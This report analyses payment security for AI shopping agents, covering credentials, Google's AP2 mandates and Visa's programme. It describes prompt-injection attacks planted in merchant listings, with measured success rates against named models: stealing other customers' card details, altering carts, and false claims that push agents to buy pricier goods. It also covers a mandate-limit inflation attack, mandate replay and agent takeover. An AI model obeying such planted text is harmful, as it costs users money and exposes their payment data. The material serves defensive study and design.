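| Mandate hash | A code computed from the mandate Ruth signed | It matches the registered mandate, which hasn't expired |
| Assurance level | 2, for a key in the laptop's secure hardware | It meets the minimum that the mandate and the shop each set |
| Counter | 48, if the last purchase was number 47 | It has gone up |
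| Action | Buy this product for $60 | The mandate permits it |
| Flag "mb" | Set: the agent is acting within its mandate | The shop repeats the mandate checks for itself |
| Flag "ha" | Not set: Ruth hasn't approved this particular purchase | The mandate doesn't require her to |

The software that runs the agent reads the web address from the live connection. If a false listing sends the agent to a copy of the shop at another address, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign in there. The counter helps detect copied keys. If two devices use the same key, sooner or later one of them will send a number that the shop has already seen, and the shop will revoke the credential. Assurance levels run from 0, for a key stored in ordinary software, to 3, for hardware that also isolates the agent's own code. Each assertion also includes the latest entry code from a log of the agent's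 actions, so deleting part of the log later will leave a visible gap.

The "ha" flag matters for larger purchases. Ruth could write a mandate that allows purchases of $100 to $300 only with her fresh approval. When the agent tries to buy the $240 vacuum cleaner, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone, and she approves it with her passkey. Her signature covers the hash of this assertion's data, so nobody can reuse it for a different purchase. After the shop verifies everything, it gives the agent a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

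Neither flag shows that a purchase is good for Ruth. The authenticator would correctly set "mb" for the $95 product in case three. In case four, Ruth would probably approve the payment on her phone, which would set "ha" as well.

### The stranger's agent, and the takeover of Ruth's own

The stranger in case one has Ruth's card number and his own agent. An ID of the kind Chan and colleagues propose wouldn't stop him, because his agent's ID would be genuine. The ID might help the police find him afterwards.

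A delegation token could stop him if the shop compares its signer with the cardholder, because without Ruth's key he can only sign as himself. If the names differ, the shop has a good reason to ask, though not proof of theft, since people do shop with a spouse's card. Under Ganesan's design, he would need Ruth's passkey to register his agent on her account. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, Visa replaces the card number with a token that works only for a particular agent. A stolen number therefore isn't enough there either, assuming the bank properly verified Ruth when somebody first added her card to an agent.

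The stranger can avoid all these checks by typing the card number into the ordinary checkout, or by having an undeclared agent do it. A credential stops him only if the shop or the bank treats orders without one differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services could slow down agents without IDs but should still serve them. A rate limit would hamper someone testing thousands of stolen cards but would hardly affect a thief buying one television.

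The problem is worse if the attacker takes over Ruth's own agent. Suppose he gets into her account with the agent's provider because she reused a password. The shop then receives an order from the right agent, for the right principal, with valid signatures and the right card. Identity checks don't help, because the agent really is Ruth's. Only the limits she set and any approval she has to give herself can still protect her. The attacker can't spend $240 on one item, but he could order several things at $95 and have them sent to his own address, unless the mandate also fixes the delivery address. A passkey check on every purchase would stop him, since he doesn't have her phone, but it wouldn't if Ruth used her passkey only once to set up a standing arrangement.

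Acharya (2025) argues in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* that a thief who steals an agent's key gains nothing, because he also needs a credential that the user has signed. This is true if the thief steals only the key. But in Acharya's design the agent may also store the signed credential, so someone who takes over the whole agent could get both.

Malicious software on Ruth's laptop is a different problem. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack in which tampered software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Secure hardware prevents such copying, but a malicious program can still request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator should reject the request, because it signs only for programs it launched. But that check is ordinary software, so an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it. The attacker could then obtain signatures for routine purchases,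 while anything that needs fresh approval would still go to Ruth's phone.

If he has the phone too and can unlock it, he can sign a new mandate with a $5,000 limit and approve each purchase himself. Every field in the assertion would be valid, and the counter would rise normally because he is using the original key. In South and colleagues' system, someone who controls Ruth's login at her identity provider could perhaps register a new agent and delegate to it. Ganesan explicitly excludes a compromised identity provider and an administrator-level attacker from the threats the design addresses. Ruth's remedy is to revoke everything, but she has to notice first. If she also runs her agent from that phone, one theft gives the attacker both the agent and the means to approve its actions.

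Under the Authority Protocol, a person with independent authority must approve any payment an agent makes to a new payee or above the agreed value, and must confirm the exact transaction with a biometric check. A company can usually find a second person to do this, but Ruth may not have one.

### Specifications and live systems

Most of these proposals have not been implemented. Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator and reports no measurements of speed, usability or deployment. Ganesan's and Acharya's security analyses are both informal. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments. Blackburn and colleagues say ChainIT's payment platform is meant to enforce their protocol in deployments that adopt it.

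Visa's system is the one that real shops use. In July 2026 Visa announced that agents had made live purchases in Europe with cards from more than 30 issuers. The participating merchants included lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. All transactions in the programme used passkeys. Alessandro Petazzi, who runs lastminute.com, said it was "early days".

Visa's Agentic Ready programme grew in November, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reports that more than 85 companies on the shops' side of the payment system had joined, including Adyen, Stripe and Worldline, alongside about 40 European banks. FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) reports a similar phase in Asia-Pacific with more than 50 partners. Visa has also partnered with OpenAI to make it easier for shops to accept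 payments that agents start, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026).

These counts are of companies preparing to take part. For comparison, more than 175 million places accept Visa cards, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*. The preparation includes basic matters such as how to identify trustworthy agents, which the Asia-Pacific partners are still testing. Joachim Brockmann of the payment firm PayOne told IT Finanzmagazin that his company's open questions include how to recognise and authorise such transactions and protect them against fraud.

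Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) says the protocol prevents impersonation, but doesn't compare fraud with and without it. It reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, which is a reason to want such a system but doesn't show that this one works. A useful trial would count the stolen-card orders the credential check stopped, those it missed, and the legitimate customers it turned away.

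Software developers' everyday practice is well behind the proposals. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors that link agents to outside services. About 88% needed a credential, and 53% relied on fixed keys, which are bearer credentials. Only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures suggest how developers handle credentials when nobody makes them do better, though the connectors aren't shop checkouts.

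### Tracking users and shutting agents out

A system that lets shops check whom an agent works for can also let companies track that person. If every shop asks Ruth's identity provider about her agent, the provider learns where she shops. South and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their remedies is to give each shop a different pseudonym for her, which keeps the shops from comparing records. Another is a credential that reveals only the facts the shop needs and that the agent can present without involving a central provider each time. They warn that such credentials take extra work to revoke and renew on a large scale.

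Chan and colleagues add that an agent's ID could work like a tracking cookie, and that governments could force companies to reveal the user behind it. Secure hardware creates a similar risk, because the evidence it produces can be recognisable across services. Ganesan's design sends services only the general assurance level, and he calls this a partial solution.

Cryptography can hide more. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the user signs a credential after a biometric check, and the agent can then prove its identity and permissions without revealing sensitive information. Acharya also uses a zero-knowledge proof, to show that a price is within the user's limit without disclosing the limit. Ruth might well want to hide her limit, since a seller who knows she will pay up to $100 has little reason to offer her agent a price of $60.

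Privacy and security sometimes conflict. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent malfunctions on several websites, each site reports the same ID, and the company running the agent shuts it down. If the agent used a different pseudonym at each site, the sites couldn't tell that their reports were about the same agent. The company could still connect the reports if it kept a list of the pseudonyms, but that list is the kind of record that raises privacy concerns.

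The other objection is that whoever approves agents can shut them out. Visa vets the agents in its programme and runs the directory that shops consult, and Mastercard does the same for its own. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer, or a small company that competes with a large one, may struggle to get in. Visa responds that the protocol is open, builds on existing web standards, and leaves shops in control of which agents they admit. That helps a shop or developer who wants to implement the protocol, but not a developer whose agent Visa declines to list.

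Chan and colleagues worry that people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to switch to a large provider. They suggest that self-run agents could get IDs from something like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. This would solve much of the access problem. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address, which fraudsters can do too. Similarly, an automatic ID would let a shop recognise a returning agent but give the shop no reason to trust it the first time.

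They also warn against relying too heavily on IDs when something goes wrong. If an attacker's agent poses as another user's, that user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Acharya counts it as an advantage that a signed record prevents a user from later denying an authorised payment. After a takeover, however, that record would be evidence against Ruth.

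## Checking a purchase against what the user authorised

A credential can show that Ruth appointed the agent, but anyone judging the $240 order also has to know what she allowed the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed attempt to pass on that information. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now turning it into a standard.

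According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection at present, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Instead of trying to prevent manipulation, it uses signed mandates, which other parties check with ordinary software, to limit what a manipulated agent can spend.

### Two mandates, each open or closed

A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to Ruth's wallet (the service that holds her card details), then to the companies that process the payment. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

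Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one authorises a specific purchase. If Ruth is there at the end, which AP2 calls "human present", she sees the final cart and approves both closed mandates herself. If she is away ("human not present"), she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

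Many descriptions of AP2 use older names. The first version covered AP2 purchases by card with the user present, and its publicity spoke of intent, cart and payment mandates. The documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks agents' payments, warns that version 0.2 is different. The names correspond roughly like this:

| Older name | What it recorded | Nearest equivalent in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
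| Intent mandate | What the user asked for | The open checkout and payment mandates |
| Cart mandate | The goods and prices, with the shop's signature | The shop's signed checkout, inside the closed checkout mandate |
| Payment mandate | Permission to charge a particular card for that cart | The closed payment mandate |

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) uses the older names even though it tests the version 0.2 code.

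### From Ruth's instruction to the payment

Ruth is usually away when her agent shops. She tells it what she wants, and it drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. A program called the trusted surface, which could be a screen in her wallet app, then shows her the drafts. It must not contain a language model, so that planted text can't manipulate it. Ruth approves the drafts, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her key. The mandates contain her conditions and the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

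When the agent later finds a product, the shop signs a checkout listing the goods and the total. The agent then writes and signs two closed mandates for the purchase. Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, so a later change to the price would be detectable.

The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet verifies the signatures, compares the purchase with Ruth's conditions, and only then releases a payment token. The agent passes the token to the shop along with the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the hash matches its current cart and that Ruth's conditions allow these goods from this shop. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

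The agent has to reveal only the conditions that each party needs, so nobody sees everything:

| | What it receives | What it can check | What it doesn't normally learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | The checkout mandates | These goods and this shop are allowed, and the cart hasn't changed | Ruth's spending limit |
| Wallet | The payment mandates | The amount, the payee and the card are within her conditions | What is in the cart |
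| Payment processor | The payment mandates, inside the token | The payment is authorised and belongs to this cart | Why the agent chose these goods |
| Ruth's bank | Possibly the payment mandate, if the wallet or card network passes it on | The amount against her limit, if it gets the mandate | What is in the cart |

This is an improvement because it gives the bank the $100 figure it lacked, while still keeping that figure from the shop.

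However, the signature on the open mandates may not be Ruth's. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets the company behind the agent sign for her after obtaining her consent. The wallet and the shop then rely on that company's claim that she consented. The same company may also run the wallet and the trusted surface, which would make the checks less independent than they appear in the table.

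### The $240 order and the $95 order

In case two, Ruth's payment mandate contains a maximum of $100. Her agent signs a closed mandate for $240 and sends it to the wallet, which compares the two numbers and refuses to release a token. The agent can't raise the limit, because that would invalidate the signature on the open mandate. The check works the same way whether the agent misread its instructions or somebody manipulated it. The shop, which never sees the limit, learns only that the payment hasn't arrived.

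The check works only if the limit is current and everyone reads it the same way. As with a delegation token, an older mandate may still be valid after Ruth lowers her limit. AP2's designers recommend the shortest practical expiry time, and the mandates in their examples last an hour, which is too short for a standing arrangement like hers. They make the agent's provider mainly responsible for letting users manage active mandates. AP2's documentation defines the limit in cents but gives one example in dollars. If one program wrote Ruth's $100 limit in cents and another read the number as dollars, the second program would apply a limit of $10,000.

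The standard conditions capture her other instructions less well. The limit applies to a whole payment, so an order for a $70 kettle and a $50 iron would fail even though she allowed $100 for each item. The standard conditions on goods list product numbers and have no categories such as "household goods", so Ruth can either list every product she might want or leave the condition out and let a $95 bottle of whisky through. No standard condition expresses her wish not to pay more than she has to. Developers can define new conditions, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed.

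So in case three the $95 order passes. The amount is under $100, the shop is on Ruth's list, the cart matches what the shop signed, and every signature is genuine. If she had listed only the $60 product, the shop would have refused the $95 one, but then she would have chosen the product herself. Having her approve the final cart might not help either, because she would see a $95 product that suits her and perhaps no sign that a $60 one exists.

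AP2's designers list manipulated product choices among the threats, and argue only that the conditions keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". Ruth loses $35 on this order. If she lets the agent reuse the payment mandate, she can also set a total budget to cap the loss across many orders.

### Using a mandate twice, or in the wrong place

Suppose the connection drops just after Ruth's agent orders washing powder. The agent doesn't know whether the order went through, so it tries again with the same mandate. The signature is still valid, so if the shop checks only the signature and the expiry time, Ruth gets two boxes.

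In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied this problem in AP2's first version. They considered honest retries, attackers who copy mandates from a company's logs, and mandates redirected from one merchant or task to another.

The proposed remedy is a program between the agent and the shop that makes two additional checks. It computes a hash from the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and rejects the request if this differs from the hash in the signed mandate. It also records a single-use number from each mandate and rejects any repeat. In simulations, the hash stopped redirected mandates, the single-use number stopped repeats at the same merchant, and neither stopped the other attack. With both checks, the program intercepted every attack and blocked no legitimate requests in a test with 5,000 requests.

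The comparison system intercepted no attacks, which was almost inevitable because Lan and colleagues built it to check only signatures and expiry times. The more useful result is that the extra checks add little delay. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took just under four milliseconds, most of it spent on the ordinary signature check. The results assume that attackers can't break the cryptography or take over the checking program. Lan and colleagues also state that their method can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining and using a valid mandate.

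Version 0.2 fixes much of this. A closed mandate is now tied to one checkout, so it doesn't work for a different cart, and an open mandate is tied to one agent. Agents must also wait for a rejection before using the same open mandate for another purchase, unless its conditions allow repeats. But a manipulated agent might ignore that rule, and wallets and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

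### A signed limit that is already too high

The wallet in case two compares the price with the limit in the mandate, but it can't check whether that is the limit Ruth intended. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two can differ.

In their example, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. The agent consists of several cooperating programs, one of which compares each draft mandate with the user's request. A software update has changed that program's instructions so that it accepts differences that seem to have a good explanation. A dishonest merchant provides an explanation by claiming in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's price tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out any restriction on who receives the money.

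The trusted surface displays the $80 maximum as headroom for checkout. The agent has not warned the user, who accepts the explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. The payment is within the valid $80 limit, so the wallet has no basis for rejecting it.

The attack works only if several things go wrong, including a weakened check and a user who doesn't question the higher number. Aviv and colleagues suggest blocking it in more than one place. Ordinary software outside the language model should enforce the rule about limits, and nothing a merchant writes should be able to raise a limit. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and refuse to sign for more than the user's limit. It must get the $50 limit directly from the user, because a manipulated agent could pass on the wrong number.

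The example comes from a wider analysis of version 0.2. Aviv and colleagues assume that the cryptography is sound, that developers follow AP2's rules for it, and that the trusted surface contains no language model. Even so, they list 48 threats across five ways of building an AP2 system. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own to demonstrate the most serious threats.

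Each threat's ranking score is the average of a standard security score and a score for risks specific to agents, both out of 10, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations and nobody had yet observed them in use. Planting false information before the user signs scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7 for high risk. Eight threats reached that threshold in at least one kind of system. Reusing a mandate scored 6.3, or 6.7 where several cooperating agents could use it at once. These scores rate severity before any defences, so they don't show how often such attacks would happen or succeed.

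A threat further down the list matters in case three. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, even though an outside seller sets the price and writes the listing. If Ruth later complains, the signed evidence may not identify who wrote the false line.

### Three kinds of manipulation by merchant text

Louck and colleagues measured how often text in a product listing made an agent act against its user. They ran the sample shopping system that Google publishes with version 0.2 and planted text in fields the merchant controls. The users, cards and merchants were fictional.

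They tested three attacks. In a card lookup attack, the text contains an instruction to fetch another customer's payment details from the wallet. In an altered cart attack, the instruction is to change the order, for example by adding an item, raising a price or sending the money elsewhere. In a false fact attack, the text contains a false claim about the products, like the one in Ruth's case three, but no instruction. The agent itself concludes from the claim that it should choose the more expensive product.

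| Attack | Model | Successes | 95% confidence interval | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79% to 96% | A request for someone else's payment details |
| Altered cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42% to 69% | A cart that differs from what the shop displayed |
| False fact | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63% to 81% | None in the signed order |

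Google's sample agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. The rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models and test cases differ. On the older model, the false fact attack worked only 23.3% of the time. The researchers also reached the first two rates by rewording the attacks over three rounds. The success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90% for the card lookup, and from 14% to 34% and then 56% for the altered cart. A determined attacker could refine the wording in the same way, though a careless one would succeed less often.

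The sample agent also had less protection than AP2 allows, because Louck and colleagues tested the version for purchases with the user present, which leaves the mandates' conditions empty. They separately checked bad orders from 27 models against the conditions that Google's other sample agent uses. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. All 597 orders with an unrequested extra passed, because the total hadn't changed.

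The false fact attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The attack succeeded 67.1% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a third product, or sought to check the stock with the merchant. Checking with the merchant won't help if the merchant is lying, but the model at least treated the claim as something to verify.

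A second set of 32 test cases gave similar results. Across 27 models from six organisations, agents acted on the false claim 71.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never acted on it, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so once. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time.

Louck and colleagues conclude that a buyer can't get a resistant model by choosing a particular vendor or price. A smaller card lookup test, with 20 attempts per model, supports the point about vendors, since Google's Gemma 4 leaked details 5% of the time and its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 95%. The evidence on price is weaker, because the two models they cite as costing the same both leaked often, at 95% and 85%.

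They also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest version into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same text on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The samples are small and the assistant only made recommendations, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Shopping agents get their product information from web pages, so Ruth would need her agent to reject false claims there, which this assistant did not do.

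### Why a defence can block two attacks and only question the third

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which checks what the agent does and mostly ignores the wording of a listing. For card lookups, it stops the agent from naming a customer. The agent instead sends its current session number, and the wallet uses the login to identify the customer and returns a single-use token for that customer's card. A manipulated agent therefore cannot request a token for another customer's card.

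To catch altered carts, A-VIP saves each product's identity and price when the shop displays them, then compares the signed cart with this record. It rejects an item the shop didn't display, a changed price, a total that doesn't add up, or a payee other than the merchant that showed the product. Delivery charges and discounts are allowed if they appear as separate lines that the shop displayed or the user authorised.

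These checks produced no false alarms in the tests, because an honest purchase doesn't need a stranger's card or an item the shop never displayed. The checks don't judge whether a sentence sounds suspicious, so rewording the attack makes no difference. A-VIP also includes a text scanner as a secondary measure, which did much worse. It wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate listings in a demanding test, and reworded attacks got past it in 79% of altered cart cases and 17% of card lookups. The cart comparison also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent's own software to record accurately what the shop displayed.

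A false fact attack leaves no mismatch for the checks to detect. Ruth's agent ordered the $95 product at its displayed price. The checks passed all 68 orders that resulted from successful false fact attacks, as they should have, because a legitimate order for an expensive product looks the same.

The only remaining clue is the higher price. A-VIP therefore looks for the cheapest product that meets the request and asks the user to confirm if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. This rule flagged all 68 orders, but it also asked for confirmation on 16 of 24 legitimate requests where the expensive product was the right choice. The user had set no budget in those 16 and had set one in the other eight.

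Ruth has set a budget, so the rule would probably let her agent buy the $95 product without asking. Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes the needless questions and leaves the protection intact, which is true if the budget is tight. A $65 limit would block the $95 product by itself, but a $100 limit would let the false listing cost her $35. The rule also misses a bad product that costs no more than the good one.

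If A-VIP did ask Ruth, she would still have to decide whether to pay the extra $35. She might look at the listing, read that the maker has discontinued the $60 product, and approve the purchase.

### Proof for disputes, and a check on what arrived

When a bad purchase gets through, Ruth and the shop may disagree about what she authorised. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and published as an open standard in March 2026, is meant to help resolve such disputes. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof, after the purchase, of what the user authorised. It doesn't stop a bad purchase from going through.

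AP2's mandates and receipts can serve the same purpose. Someone investigating a complaint can recompute the hashes to confirm that the goods, the payment and the receipts belong together. AP2's specification doesn't settle how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator gets them.

Such records would be useful in case two. If a wallet had wrongly paid the $240, the mandate would show Ruth's limit of $100. In case three they could work against her, because they would prove that the agent had authority to spend $95. A copy of the false listing would help her, but the mandates don't require the agent to keep one. Who bears the loss depends on more than the signatures.

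None of this shows whether the shop sent the right goods. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), of the company Evolutionairy AI, propose a specification for a neutral check of this after the purchase. They point out that an agent can have valid authority and pay an honest merchant who delivers exactly what it ordered, and still harm the user by ordering the wrong thing.

Under RAILS, the parties turn the order into a signed record of what counts as fulfilling it and what evidence they will accept. If Ruth's agent orders five kilograms of washing powder, the record might require a delivery receipt and the weight on the packaging. After delivery, checkers compare this evidence with the order. Some are simple programs that check numbers and receipts, while others can be language models or people. RAILS then combines their findings into a decision about whether the seller and the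 agent did their jobs, who was at fault and what the loss was. The decision leads to an instruction to release the money, refund it or impose a penalty, and this can stay provisional until any appeal period ends.

The central rule is that no significant payment decision may rest on evidence weaker than the parties agreed to accept. The parties could decide, for instance, that the agent's own report is not enough. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also warn against relying on a language model as the only judge, since it can be biased or manipulated.

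RAILS could in principle catch case three. The signed record could require the cheapest product that meets Ruth's needs, and a checker could discover that the $60 one was still on sale. But somebody has to think of that requirement beforehand and define "meets her needs" precisely enough to check. If the agent writes the record, it may misunderstand Ruth there as well. Collecting evidence and holding back payment also cost money, an expense easier to justify for the $40,000 machine part in one of the paper's examples than for a $95 household purchase.

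## Signs of misuse when the authority is valid

Ruth's $95 order passes every check of identity and scope, so only the purchase itself could reveal misuse. Banks have had the same problem for decades with powers of attorney, legal documents that let one person act for another, the principal, in money or other matters. Suppose Ruth signs one for her son and he takes it to her bank. The signature is genuine and the document allows him to withdraw her money, but the bank doesn't know whether he will spend it on her new roof or his own holiday.

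### What a human agent owes the principal

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* is a model law from 2006 that US states can adopt. Section 114 imposes three duties that a power of attorney can't remove. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise serve her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she granted. Unless she decides otherwise, he must also be loyal, take ordinary care, avoid conflicts of interest that would affect his judgement, and keep records.

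If Ruth's son buys himself a car with her money, he may be within his authority and still break his duty to her. A bank clerk can hardly check this, because it depends on what Ruth expects and what her son knows of her expectations. The Act's official comments give the example of a principal who wants to invest in her agent's business to help the family. To a bank, that would look like an agent taking her money for himself. The Act doesn't treat a benefit to the agent as a breach in itself, since most agents are relatives who own property with the principal or expect to inherit from her. It also entitles agents to reasonable pay.

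Section 201 has a simpler rule for the riskiest acts, requiring the document to authorise each one expressly. General authority over Ruth's finances doesn't allow her son to make gifts, change who will receive an account when she dies, create or revoke a trust, or pass his authority to someone else. A clerk can check whether the document grants the power to make gifts without judging anyone's motives. Even an authorised gift can be disloyal, though, because the son's other duties still apply.

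This idea would carry over well to software. A mandate could allow household shopping in general but require an express grant before the agent buys gift cards, starts a subscription, changes the delivery address or hands the job to another agent. This rule would help against a takeover of Ruth's agent but not against the false listing in case three, because that purchase is ordinary household shopping.

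A bank that suspects the son has few ways to find out more. He has to show his records to Ruth, her guardian, a protective agency or a court, among others, but not to the bank. If he asks the bank to accept the document, Section 116 lets the bank petition a court to review his conduct. If Ruth objects, the court must dismiss the petition unless it finds that she is no longer capable of revoking his authority. An explanatory note published by the Maine Legislature confirms that people who deal with an agent don't have to investigate him. A shop that suspects an AI agent likewise has few ways to see the logs that the agent's provider keeps.

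### How people misuse a power of attorney

In 2009 a New York jury convicted Anthony Marshall of stealing from his mother, the philanthropist Brooke Astor, who had Alzheimer's disease. Marshall managed her finances under a power of attorney, and his most serious conviction was for giving himself a raise of about $1 million for this work. Paying someone to manage money is normal, so the raise was suspicious mainly because of its size. The wider dispute became public after Astor's grandson went to court over her care.

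The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, gives a more everyday, hypothetical example in *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019). A woman's son holds her power of attorney, and her daughter tells the bank that he is exploiting their mother. The bank then finds recent card payments at casinos and liquor stores where the mother had never shopped. A teller remembers that the mother came in several times with her son to withdraw cash. These signs were present before the daughter contacted the bank, but the bank connected them only afterwards.

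*Elder Financial Exploitation*, from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), lists the usual ways people steal from an older person they know. They transfer money to themselves, write themselves cheques, pay their own bills from the victim's account, or shop with the victim's card. Most make little effort to hide it.

Agents can also give themselves gifts or name themselves as beneficiaries of an account. Sometimes the principal has enough money for her bills, but they go unpaid because the agent is spending it elsewhere. Some agents control the principal's phone and post to isolate her, which makes it hard for anyone to ask her what she wants. All of these signs except the last can easily have an innocent explanation. Ruth's son may be withdrawing more cash because she now pays a cleaner, and a bill may be unpaid because Ruth is disputing it.

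### Losses to trusted people and to strangers

US banks and other financial firms must report suspected crimes to the government. The CFPB studied a random sample of 1,051 reports filed between April 2013 and September 2017 about elder financial exploitation, the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property. About 7% involved a fiduciary, someone legally required to manage another person's money for that person's benefit, such as an agent under a power of attorney. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the suspects were strangers in 51% of the reports and people the victim knew in 36%.

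| Suspect | Reports with a loss to the older person | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the victim knew | 79% | $50,200 | $23,200 |
| Family member | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

The last three rows are all subsets of the second, and they overlap because a daughter can also be a fiduciary. The fiduciary average is rough because only about 74 reports, or 7 per cent of the sample, involved a fiduciary, and the CFPB calculated average losses from the reports in which the older person had lost the entire amount. But the median loss is also highest for fiduciaries, so a few very large thefts probably don't explain the whole difference.

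FinCEN received 155,415 reports between June 2022 and June 2023, involving more than $27 billion. About 80% concerned scams by strangers and 20% theft by trusted people. The average amount was $129,483 for scams and $98,863 for theft, or $70,695 without two unusually large thefts. This seems to reverse the CFPB's result, but FinCEN counted all suspicious activity, including failed attempts, whereas the CFPB's averages cover money that older people lost. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show whether strangers have overtaken relatives.

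Banks and other firms also report far more than they used to. FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Reports Filed by Financial Institutions Help Protect Elders* puts the number of reports at about 2,000 a month in 2013 and nearly 7,500 in August 2019. By the second half of 2023 it was close to 16,000. Exploitation may have increased, but there are also more older people, and firms have become more aware of the problem.

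Victims seldom report people they trust. According to AARP (2023), 87.5% of people over 60 who are exploited by someone they know don't report it to the authorities, compared with about a third of those exploited by strangers. At these rates, there are eight cases for every one reported when the victim knows the exploiter, and about one and a half when the exploiter is a stranger.

AARP estimates that older Americans lose $28.3 billion a year, 72% of it to people they know. The estimate corrects for the difference in reporting, so the 72% depends heavily on how accurate the reporting rates are. Earlier estimates of the total ranged from $2.9 billion to $273.5 billion.

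### What bank reports leave out

The CFPB estimates that the 63,500 reports from 2017 cover fewer than 2% of that year's cases. It calculated a total of about 3.7 million cases by multiplying the 71 million Americans aged 60 and over by 5.2%, one of the lower survey estimates of the share of older people who are victims. We can't tell from the reports how the other cases differ from those the banks noticed, but presumably many of the thieves were more careful or took less at a time. FinCEN says its lower figures for theft by trusted people could mean that such theft is less common or that banks are worse at detecting it.

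The reports also contain nothing about loyal agents. Even if half of all disloyal agents make unusual cash withdrawals, a bank can't tell how much weight to give this sign unless it knows what share of loyal agents do the same. FinCEN found that adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the thefts by trusted people. But adult children also do much of the honest work of managing their parents' money, so a bank shouldn't become suspicious just because the agent is the customer's son.

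Small losses may not appear in these statistics. A bank has to report suspicious activity only when it totals at least $5,000, though it may report smaller amounts. Ruth's agent would have to make the $35 mistake in case three 143 times before her loss reached that threshold. Even if AI agents were costing millions of people small sums, few of the losses might be reported.

### The same signs in an AI agent

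Some of the signs have a fairly close equivalent in software, but they often mean something different.

| Sign in a human agent | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the agent | A payment to an attacker's account | The bank, if it knows whom Ruth normally pays |
| Gifts | Gift cards, or goods sent to a stranger | The shop, which sees the goods and the address |
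| Changed beneficiaries | A changed delivery address, saved payee or recovery email | The shop or bank that receives the change |
| Unpaid bills despite available funds | A missed payment, perhaps because a login failed | The creditor sees the missed payment, and the bank sees the money |
| Sudden departure from habit | New shops, brands or shopping hours | Only a company with a record of Ruth's habits |
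| Isolation of the principal | An agent that answers or deletes messages meant for Ruth | Someone who can reach her another way |

Unpaid bills are much weaker evidence of misuse by an AI agent than by a person. If Ruth's son manages her money and doesn't pay her electricity bill, he may be spending the money on himself. If her AI agent doesn't pay it, most likely something broke. The electricity company should still contact her, but it has little reason to suspect theft.

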